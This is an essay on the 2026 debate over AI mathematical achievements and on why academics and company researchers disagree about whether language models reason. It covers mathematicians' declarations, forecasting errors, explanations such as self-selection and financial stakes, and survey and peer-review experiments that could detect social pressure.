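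The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, came three weeks later. It concerns puzzles with *n* switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but according to the hypothesis the time must still grow at least as fast as 2^(*δn*), for some fixed *δ* above zero. If *δ* were 0.1, every ten extra switches would at least double the time.

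OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's method beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. The method is useless in practice, but that doesn't weaken the refutation, because the hypothesis is about what happens as puzzles grow without limit.

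Voss also reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi were reviewing OpenAI's proof. They were still the natural people to check it, even though it refuted a hypothesis they had proposed. Mathematicians don't usually lose standing when a reasonable conjecture fails. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who once worked on AI safety at OpenAI, was just as relaxed about changing his mind. The refuted hypothesis was a stronger version of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems with solutions that are quick to check are not quick to solve. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he says the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. Another AI proof in November raised it to 96%.

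### The Riemann hypothesis

Tim Santens wrote in October that he had considered even a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction" until OpenAI proved it. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with Claude, was in Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

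Four days after the release, when Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved another long-standing conjecture, Aaronson wrote that he expected "boatloads of morons" to deny that AI could have done it. He also expected their claims to go viral on Bluesky and elsewhere. He said he would listen to experts who found a real technical problem, but wrote that "my patience for arguing with the flat-earthers is at an end".

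It is a mistake to deny a computer-checked proof because a machine found it, and losing credibility for that mistake is not social pressure in the sense used here. The insult might still discourage people who have made no such mistake. For example, a linguist might accept the proof but doubt that the model understood it, and readers less careful than Aaronson could easily group her with the flat-earthers. Aaronson names none of the deniers and doesn't count them, so his post is better evidence of his exasperation than of how common denial is. It also suggests that the deniers had support, since he thought they had "an eager audience".

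The same post contains slight evidence that researchers can now credit AI openly. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had solved a famous problem about connecting the points of a network as cheaply as possible. They stated in their paper that its main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", with minimal human intellectual intervention. The experiments on workers who use AI suggest that this admission would reduce the credit they get for the result. They might not have made it if they had also expected colleagues to shun them.

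Other mathematicians credited models with solving problems but doubted that they could do the rest of the job. OpenAI's results in August included an example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. The result drew on earlier work by Andreas Thom, who says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession* that AI solves problems "in a very clever way", but that the new concepts came from people working through the proof. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard found that the best models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and the hard parts only briefly. These doubts are narrower than the doubt that a machine can do research mathematics at all, and a later model could prove them wrong too.

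### "Don't believe the hype"

In early June, soon after the unit distance result, more than 150 professors backed a declaration that warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI. Futurism called it "perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet" to claims about AI's ability to solve hard mathematical problems. Readers of the Futurism article could reasonably have concluded that mathematicians thought the models were no good.

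A working group of 16 people spent eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), after a workshop in September 2025. The group writes that AI "may already have initiated a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics. One of its four recommendations to policymakers is "Don't believe the hype." The group explains that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and it advises officials to consult experts instead of relying on press releases, which would be good advice even if every company had told the truth.

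The group comes closest to the reasoning dispute when it objects to companies presenting success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of "general reasoning capacities". Someone who believes that models reason can agree with this objection, because a model might reason very well about prime numbers but badly about employment law, and a proof in number theory wouldn't reveal its weakness in law.

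Terence Tao signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. A commenter in the Hacker News thread of the same name quoted his endorsement, which includes the words "I wholeheartedly endorse the statements and recommendations in this declaration". A week before, OpenAI had published a video in which he praised its products' potential to support research. These positions are compatible, since a person can think that a tool is powerful and that its maker exaggerates, hides its methods and fails to credit others.

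Other supporters of the declaration, which had more than 3,000 signatures by August, had very different habits. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist quoted in The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, generally avoids reading AI-generated text. Bryna Kra, who helped to write the declaration, attended a meeting at OpenAI's offices in August about the future of the field. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who also helped to write it, described the drafters' relations to AI as "extremely varied" in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. A signature is therefore very weak evidence of what the signatory thinks models can do.

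The warning was more useful for judging motives than for predicting events. An official who took it to mean that AI was unlikely to do important mathematics would have been badly wrong within months.

The declaration's drafters also fear that hiring committees and funders will reward the use of AI for its own sake and so disadvantage mathematicians who refuse to use products from companies they disapprove of. They recommend that funders consider the declaration's values when assessing projects that involve both academics and industry, which could disadvantage people who work with AI companies. Neither effect depends on whether a mathematician believes that models reason.

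### Credit, secrecy and the company one keeps

Many of the angriest complaints in 2026 came from people who accepted AI's abilities. After the October release, Henry Wilton wrote in Proofs and Prompts that a company trying to ruin mathematics as a community could hardly have chosen a better method. The company had not named its papers' authors or submitted the papers to journals. It also had not explained how it chose the problems or how often its models had failed. The models had learned from work that mathematicians made available for free.

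Wilton hadn't checked the proofs yet and thought doing so would take months, but he didn't call them worthless. He said he cared a lot about several of the problems, and he feared that OpenAI had used up a resource mathematicians had built over decades. The missing failure rates are relevant to capability, but asking for them is ordinary scientific practice, whichever side benefits from the answer.

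Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden working group, made a similar complaint about secrecy to Sloman for *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (2026). Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

Mathematicians issued several joint statements in the same months, and it is easy to mistake any of them for disbelief.

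| Statement | Who backed it | Main complaint | View of AI's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration (June) | Over 150 professors at first | Hype, poor attribution, secrecy | Already changing mathematics, sometimes unreliable |
| Fields medallists' declaration (September) | 25 medallists, then over 7,000 others | Mass-produced proofs could harm human understanding | Able to produce proofs in bulk |
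| Letter to the Royal Society (September) | 42 of its mathematician Fellows | AI is advancing dangerously fast | Very high |
| Association for Human Mathematics (October) | A new group of mathematicians | OpenAI published results nobody had asked for | Able to solve open problems |

Tao (2026) announced that he was one of the 25 medallists. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well", but he agreed with them that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. He thought mathematicians could come to understand AI's proofs together, as they had with human proofs too long for one person to absorb. The two sides did not disagree about what the models could do.

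Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, responds to the suspicion that warnings about AI are "just hype from the AI companies" by saying that mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves. The signatories' position is almost the opposite of AI scepticism.

Tao supported that letter too, but he couldn't sign it because he had worked with the AI industry. The rule makes sense for a letter meant to show that the alarm is independent of the companies, but it also denied a collaborator a chance to be heard, whatever he believed about the models. Harris had already objected to OpenAI's video with Tao, telling AFP that it was "not healthy" to keep turning to one person as the voice of mathematics (The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). By September Tao himself was calling the video "that infamous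 advertisement" (Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). He had grown more worried about how the companies behaved, though he was no less impressed by their models.

Before explaining why he had not signed the medallists' declaration, Gowers disclosed that he had contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models but had never taken money from the company. He hoped, "perhaps naive[ly]", that readers would not dismiss him because of these ties. He also feared that the mathematical community might become bitterly divided.

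By the autumn, prominent mathematicians were more worried about seeming too close to an AI company than about saying that its models were good at mathematics. None of them reports losing a post or a paper. Jacob Tsimerman shocked many colleagues in July when he accepted a Fields Medal and announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. The next month about 40 people, including Kra, came to the meeting he had helped organise at OpenAI. These are among the most secure people in the profession, however. A doctoral student who took a summer job at OpenAI might have had a colder reception.

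People who objected to OpenAI's conduct also faced ridicule. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and Aaronson reports that social media users widely mocked the sentence. He joined in, imagining a colleague asking Ramanujan why he was proving all those identities. But he also wanted mathematicians to hold AI companies to account, and thought that only asking the companies to leave open problems alone was untenable.

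### What physicists say in public and in private

Physicists had a version of the argument in March, before any of these results. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) describes a session on careers at the American Physical Society's meeting in Denver. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, told a room of young researchers that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He said the machines were growing about tenfold each year, while "we are not growing much smarter". The audience laughed. He added that people might be no more able to understand a theory of everything than cats are to understand chess.

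Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who said he was speaking personally, disagreed strongly. He argued that good physicists ask good questions, and that this was still entirely a human ability. He also said that language models give "the consensus response" and that AI could not give any other.

The university professor was enthusiastic and the company employee had doubts, the reverse of what one would expect if everyone repeated their workplace's opinion, though two speakers can't show what is typical. Ginsberg's disclaimer may mean that he wanted to keep his employer out of it, or only that companies like such disclaimers. He evidently felt able to doubt his employer's technology in front of a journalist.

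Neither man's argument was very good. Schwartz measured intelligence by the number of parameters in a model, but a model's intelligence does not grow in proportion to its size. Ginsberg's remark about consensus proved wrong two months later, when a model disproved a conjecture that most experts believed. His point about questions held up better, since Erdős had asked the question. The two men disagreed less than it sounded, because both independently predicted that AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade.

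David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, says that scientists at a closed meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gave AI more credit than they do in public. Such a gap is one sign of social pressure, and it matters that these scientists work at one of the world's most prestigious research centres.

It is still one attendee's report of what other people said. Nobody has published a recording or compared the remarks with what the same scientists said elsewhere. People in a closed room may also exaggerate or try out opinions they don't hold firmly, so what they say in private isn't necessarily what they believe. They may keep quiet in public to avoid discouraging their students, rather than because they fear their colleagues, though Schwartz did say the discouraging thing to a room full of students.

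### Who was wrong about the pace

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders, whom many people suspected of hype, had expected slightly too much.

Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of the year, but it was 94% by September.

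Todd had some interest in finding that the doubters were wrong, because he was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most forecasters and had co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. But he published his own miss of 62 percentage points, and revenue and benchmark scores leave less room for interpretation than a word like "reasoning". Scoring forecasts of those measures can't settle the reasoning dispute, though, because a forecaster could have predicted 94% exactly while believing that the models would get there by retrieval.

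Todd's findings also make it harder to dismiss a forecast because a company made it. On his evidence, someone who simply believed the companies' leaders would have done better over those 18 months than someone who believed the superforecasters. The mathematicians who warned in June about commercial incentives were still right that those incentives existed.

Todd recorded forecasting errors but not whether anyone lost standing because of them. There is no obvious case of a superforecaster or an AI expert who lost a position over a bad forecast. That may be because the errors were so widely shared. Colleagues who had also expected too little were unlikely to criticize a forecaster much for the same mistake.

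## What else could explain the divide?

Proponents and sceptics could end up in separate workplaces, disagreeing about the same models, even if no one were rewarded or penalised for their views. Several explanations would account for this, and each fits some of the evidence better than the others do.

### Where people choose to work

Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, half of them proponents and half sceptics. 40% of the proponents join companies, because they want to build the models they believe in, while only 10% of the sceptics do. The companies employ 200 proponents and 50 sceptics, so 80% of their researchers are proponents. The other 300 proponents and 450 sceptics remain in universities, so only 40% of academics are proponents. The two workplaces differ by 40 percentage points, although nobody has changed their mind or felt any pressure.

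*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into industry. If these graduates were evenly split between proponents and sceptics, and 85% of the proponents and 55% of the sceptics went into industry, the overall rate would still be 70%. About 61% of company researchers would then be proponents, compared with 25% of academics, so universities would look much more sceptical than companies.

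Self-selection could easily explain why a company's staff expect more of AI than academics do. It is less useful for explaining disagreements that aren't between companies and universities. In the 2022 metasurvey, for example, answers to the question about understanding seem to have differed more between Americans and Europeans than between academics and company researchers. Self-selection also doesn't explain why researchers overestimated support for scaling, unless they heard more from companies than from universities.

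Social pressure can itself cause self-selection. If sceptics avoid AI companies because they expect managers to sideline them, counting who works where won't reveal the pressure.

### Money and expertise

Tal Linzen told Quanta Magazine that it is confusing to pretend a scientific conversation is happening when some participants "have a stake in a company that's potentially worth $50 billion." He was working at both New York University and Google at the time.

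A financial stake differs from social pressure. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a reason to think well of its models even if she never discusses them with anyone.

Academics' expertise also gives them a stake in the dispute. Christopher Callison-Burch said learning what GPT-3 could do gave him a "career-existential crisis". A linguist who has spent twenty years on grammar has less to offer engineers if a model can learn it from raw text, so she has a reason to hope the model's success is shallow. But some academics gain from AI's importance. R. Thomas McCoy said any faculty member whose work is close to AI gets typecast as "an AI person", though he would most enjoy exploring odd corners of grammar.

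Researchers are also hard to divide into those with company ties and those without. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), 27.65% of the papers studied had at least one author from industry, but only 2.68% came entirely from industry. About nine in ten papers with an industry author therefore also had an author from outside industry.

Money explains why people might lean towards conclusions that suit them, but it doesn't explain why some people accept inconvenient ones. Callison-Burch and Christopher Potts both had a stake in their existing expertise, yet both admitted that GPT-3 was much better than they had expected.

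### What "understanding" means

Some of the disagreement would remain even if no one had a stake in the answer. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, found that people who credit models with understanding mostly rely on performance, such as convincing text and high benchmark scores. People who deny it usually require concepts, meaning internal models of things and their causes. A language model can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt a tickle, so on the stricter view it doesn't understand the word. Physicists have a similar dispute over quantum mechanics, which critics have long said gives the right numbers without any conceptual understanding.

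Two people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it understands. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether an enormous system of correlations might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding. If it did, part of the dispute would be about whether to extend the word "understanding" to cover it.

Differing definitions can't explain the whole divide. Sébastien Bubeck and Subbarao Kambhampati also disagree about what happens inside a model, which is a question of fact. And the forecasters who expected much lower benchmark scores in 2026 were wrong regardless of how understanding is defined. A survey could measure how much definitions matter by giving a precise one to a random half of its respondents. If the two camps were much closer in that half than in the other, much of their disagreement would be about words.

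### What people have tried

Researchers may also disagree because they saw the models do different things. When Nazneen Rajani asked GPT-3 whether women should be allowed to vote, the answer was no. She also found that she could teach the model a new task in three or four lines of ordinary language. Someone who saw only the first result would have thought much less of the model than someone who saw only the second.

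Sam Bowman could follow the field's progress unusually closely because he checked the results that researchers submitted to a leading benchmark. He noticed that more and more of the progress came from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale, which convinced him that scale mattered most. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton, learned what ChatGPT could do from a student who showed her a paper with her name on it and asked her to explain a few points. As she leafed through it to refresh her memory, he burst out laughing, because ChatGPT had written it. She had only a few minutes to look at it before class, but she said it read like something she would write.

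Someone who uses a free chatbot may be judging a weaker model than a colleague who pays for one. People also hear different opinions depending on where they read. Liam Dugan read Substack newsletters for what he called "the angry linguistics side" and went to Twitter for the people who favoured scaling. A researcher who used only one of the two would have had a poor idea of what the other camp thought.

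Exposure explains sudden changes of mind like Potts's, but not why people who know the same result still disagree, as Bubeck and Kambhampati do about the unit distance problem.

### Caution after earlier disappointments

A sceptic may have seen the good results and still doubt them, because earlier ones proved misleading. BERT, for example, did very well on a test of argument comprehension. One question gave the argument that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to decide whether this fitted better with the statement that car theft is a felony or the statement that it is not. A human reader sees that the argument makes sense only if car theft is a felony, but BERT could often pick the right statement just by noticing words such as "not".

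Mitchell and Krakauer warn that much larger models may use correlations too subtle for anyone to notice. This is a reasonable worry about benchmarks, but if people applied it to every success, no test could count in a model's favour. It also applies less to a new proof, because a clue about which answer is correct does not supply the steps of an argument.

Such caution should fade as a model passes more checks. Suppose two researchers hear that a model has passed a hard reasoning test. One remembers BERT and gives a 20% chance that the ability is real, while the other gives 60%. The model then passes again with the obvious clues removed. If a model with the ability passes this kind of check 90% of the time and a model without it passes 20% of the time, the first researcher should now be 53% confident and the second 87%. If the model passes another such check, independent of the first, they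 should be at 84% and 97%, which narrows the gap between them from 40 points to 13.

These figures are invented, but they show what reasonable caution looks like over time. Such caution explains why sceptics were slow to believe the results of 2020, but it doesn't explain well why someone's confidence hasn't changed after many good checks.

### Misjudging minds

People may also apply different standards to machines and humans without noticing. Animal behaviour researchers have long argued about this.

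The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals", or to our own animal-like characteristics. *Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997) describes a gorilla at a Chicago zoo who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that she had a confused maternal instinct, since people had raised her and taught her parenting with a stuffed toy. De Waal pointed out that nobody would use a man's childhood around a kennel as a reason to question his kindness to an injured dog.

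De Waal's main argument doesn't transfer to language models. He held that when closely related species behave alike, the simplest assumption is that their mental processes are similar too. A model shares no ancestors with us and learned from human writing, so it could resemble us for other reasons. He also warned that resemblance can mislead. For example, a rhesus monkey that seems to be grinning with delight is showing submission.

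The philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhumans against an exaggerated idea of human ability, transfers better because it concerns how we judge humans. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) cites experiments in which humans sat in a familiar caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. He also answers the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. An infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from thousands of angles and may replay the experience in sleep, so Buckner would count this as tens of thousands of examples, not one. This narrows the gap, but a language model is still trained on far more words than any child hears, and Buckner deliberately left language out of his article.

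Others have applied the idea to language. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how a critic might demand near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing human slips. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, discuss a study in which people outperformed models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had been given no such help. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may fail a question about someone's false belief because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible answers show the relevant ability.

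The opposite error is to see a mind where there is none. Researchers call this the "Eliza effect", after Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple program, which convinced people that it understood them. Each camp can accuse the other of bias, but the accusation settles nothing until someone tests the model fairly. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro suggests asking sceptics to name in advance a test that would change their minds. The test should be possible to run, and passing it should also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. Proponents should likewise say which failures would change their minds.

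Bias would explain why someone keeps changing her standards after models meet them. It affects what people say in private too, so a biased sceptic will still call models mere imitators in an anonymous questionnaire, while someone who thinks models reason but is afraid to say so publicly might not.

### Hiding an answer in a number

Some people may not trust even an anonymous questionnaire. A list experiment offers more protection because respondents never answer the sensitive question directly. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give one group a list of, say, four harmless statements. The other group gets the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I think current language models reason". Each person reports only how many statements are true of them. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40% of respondents hold the sensitive view.

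If only 25% of the same academics, when asked directly, said that models reason, that would suggest many were hiding this view. At companies, the sensitive statement would be that models do not reason. If the two methods gave the same figure, that would be evidence against people hiding their views from surveys, though they might still keep quiet in meetings.

Nobody seems to have used the list method to study views about machine reasoning, but Roberts and St. John (2014) used it on biologists at British universities in *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*. When asked directly, 29% admitted to inappropriate co-authorship, while the list method gave an estimate of 68.7%. For taking someone else's idea, it gave an impossible estimate of minus 32%. Only about 100 people completed the lists, and the standard error was around 12 percentage points. Cutting it to 3 would take 16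 times as many people, or about 1,600, more than three times the number who completed the metasurvey.

*Unraveling honest responding*, a review of ways to get truthful answers, reports that the method worked in only 52% of experiments. It can be used on beliefs as well as behaviour. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* used it in Germany and the United States by adding a statement that denied human-caused climate change.

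### Signing one's name

A simpler study would ask every researcher the same questions, but tell a randomly chosen half that their answers will appear under their names. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in where they work, what they own, which models they have used and how they define reasoning. If academics were more sceptical when told they would be named, or company researchers more enthusiastic, differences in these characteristics could not easily explain it.

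A survey could test for social pressure by asking some researchers to sign their answers and letting others reply anonymously. If both groups gave the same answers, that would count against pressure, provided that equal numbers replied. If half the sceptics at companies refused to sign, the remaining signed answers would be misleading, and the refusals would themselves be evidence of pressure. There seems to be no such study of AI researchers.

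Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists to judge statements by prominent economists and randomly varied the source given for each. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Ideological bias and argument from authority among economists* (2019), agreement fell significantly when a statement was attributed to a less mainstream source or to no one. A similar experiment could attribute the same statement about AI reasoning to an OpenAI engineer, a linguist or no one. It would show whether academics discount what company researchers say, but not whether they are afraid to agree with it. Some discount would also be reasonable, since the engineer has a financial interest.

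### The same paper with the opposite result

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested peer review directly by giving 75 reviewers versions of the same paper, some with reversed conclusions. The reviewers came from a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology, and behaviourists denied that rewarding children for an activity undermines their interest in it. Mahoney wrote a fictitious experiment on this question and, for some reviewers, swapped the labels on two curves so that the data contradicted the behaviourist view.

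On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the same methods an average of 4.2 when the results supported their presumed view and 2.4 when they didn't. Their recommendations on whether to publish averaged 3.2 and 1.8, respectively. The manuscript also accidentally described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the reviewers who saw welcome results noticed the mistake, compared with 71% of those who saw unwelcome ones. The mistake was equally wrong in both versions, although a surprising result may deserve closer reading. There were only about 15 reviewers in each group, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

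A larger medical trial had similar results. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises how 210 reviewers judged two versions of a report, one reporting a positive finding and the other reporting no difference. They were more likely to recommend the positive version, gave its methods higher marks and found fewer errors in it.

That preference could distort a study of AI papers, because "models reason" may sound more positive than "models don't reason". Both versions should therefore report an equally clear finding. For instance, one could report that changing the names in a puzzle left accuracy intact, and the other that it destroyed accuracy. Lower marks from academics for the version that favoured models would show that proponents are penalised for their conclusion, and lower marks from company reviewers for the other version would show the same for sceptics. Similar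 marks for both versions would be strong evidence against both complaints, at least in peer review.

AI researchers already run experiments on their own reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, to two policies on using language models, and compared reviews of 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* tested whether reviewers follow one another. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) showed some participants a flawed paper and then a corrected version to see whether they stuck to their first scores. None of these experiments varied whether a paper concluded that models reason, but they suggest that an experiment that did so would be practical.

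### Following people who change jobs

The best way to distinguish self-selection from pressure is to follow people as they move from universities to companies and record what they say both publicly and in confidence.

| Explanation | Private view after joining a company | Public statements after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Favourable already, and unchanged | Unchanged |
| Exposure to better models | More favourable | More favourable |
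| Financial stake | May become more favourable | More favourable, especially among shareholders |
| Social pressure | Unchanged at first | More favourable, or silent |

Pressure could eventually change private views too, because people may come to believe what they keep saying. It would therefore help to track the views of people who leave AI companies. If their doubts reappeared in public as soon as they left, pressure would be a likely cause, whereas people persuaded by better models should stay convinced. Yann LeCun criticised language models both before and after he left Meta, but he was too senior to be typical.

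*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) followed the same authors as they moved between conferences. It separated changes in what they studied from changes in where they sent work on the same topics. The changes in where they sent work accounted for 58% of the gain by general machine learning conferences. A study of employers could similarly separate companies that hire optimists from companies whose researchers become optimistic after they arrive.

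The closest comparison from another science is research on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds and other assets to stimulate the economy. Central banks that study it are judging their own policy, much as AI companies test their own models. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies. All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. Among central bank researchers, reporting an effect one standard deviation larger went with a later career gain of about half a rank, such as halfway from economist to senior economist. Of the 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38% said managers always review papers before release.

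Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, replied that a few extreme estimates accounted for much of the difference. Both had written papers included in the original comparison while at the Bank of England, so they had an interest in the answer, but their statistical point is good. With methods less sensitive to extreme values, the gap in the estimated peak effect on output shrank from 0.164 to 0.018, and in most of their tests they could no longer rule out that the two groups reported the same effects. The findings about careers and more positive language held up.

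Fabo and colleagues say that they have no direct evidence on whether believers in quantitative easing simply choose to work at central banks. They did find a useful exception in Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders opposed the policy. Studies with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects on output than academic studies did, though the evidence was statistically weak. Economists who doubted the policy may also have preferred to work there. LeCun's new company could be a similar exception in AI, because he doubts language models. If researchers who joined it became more critical of language models in public but not in private, the pressure would be on proponents.
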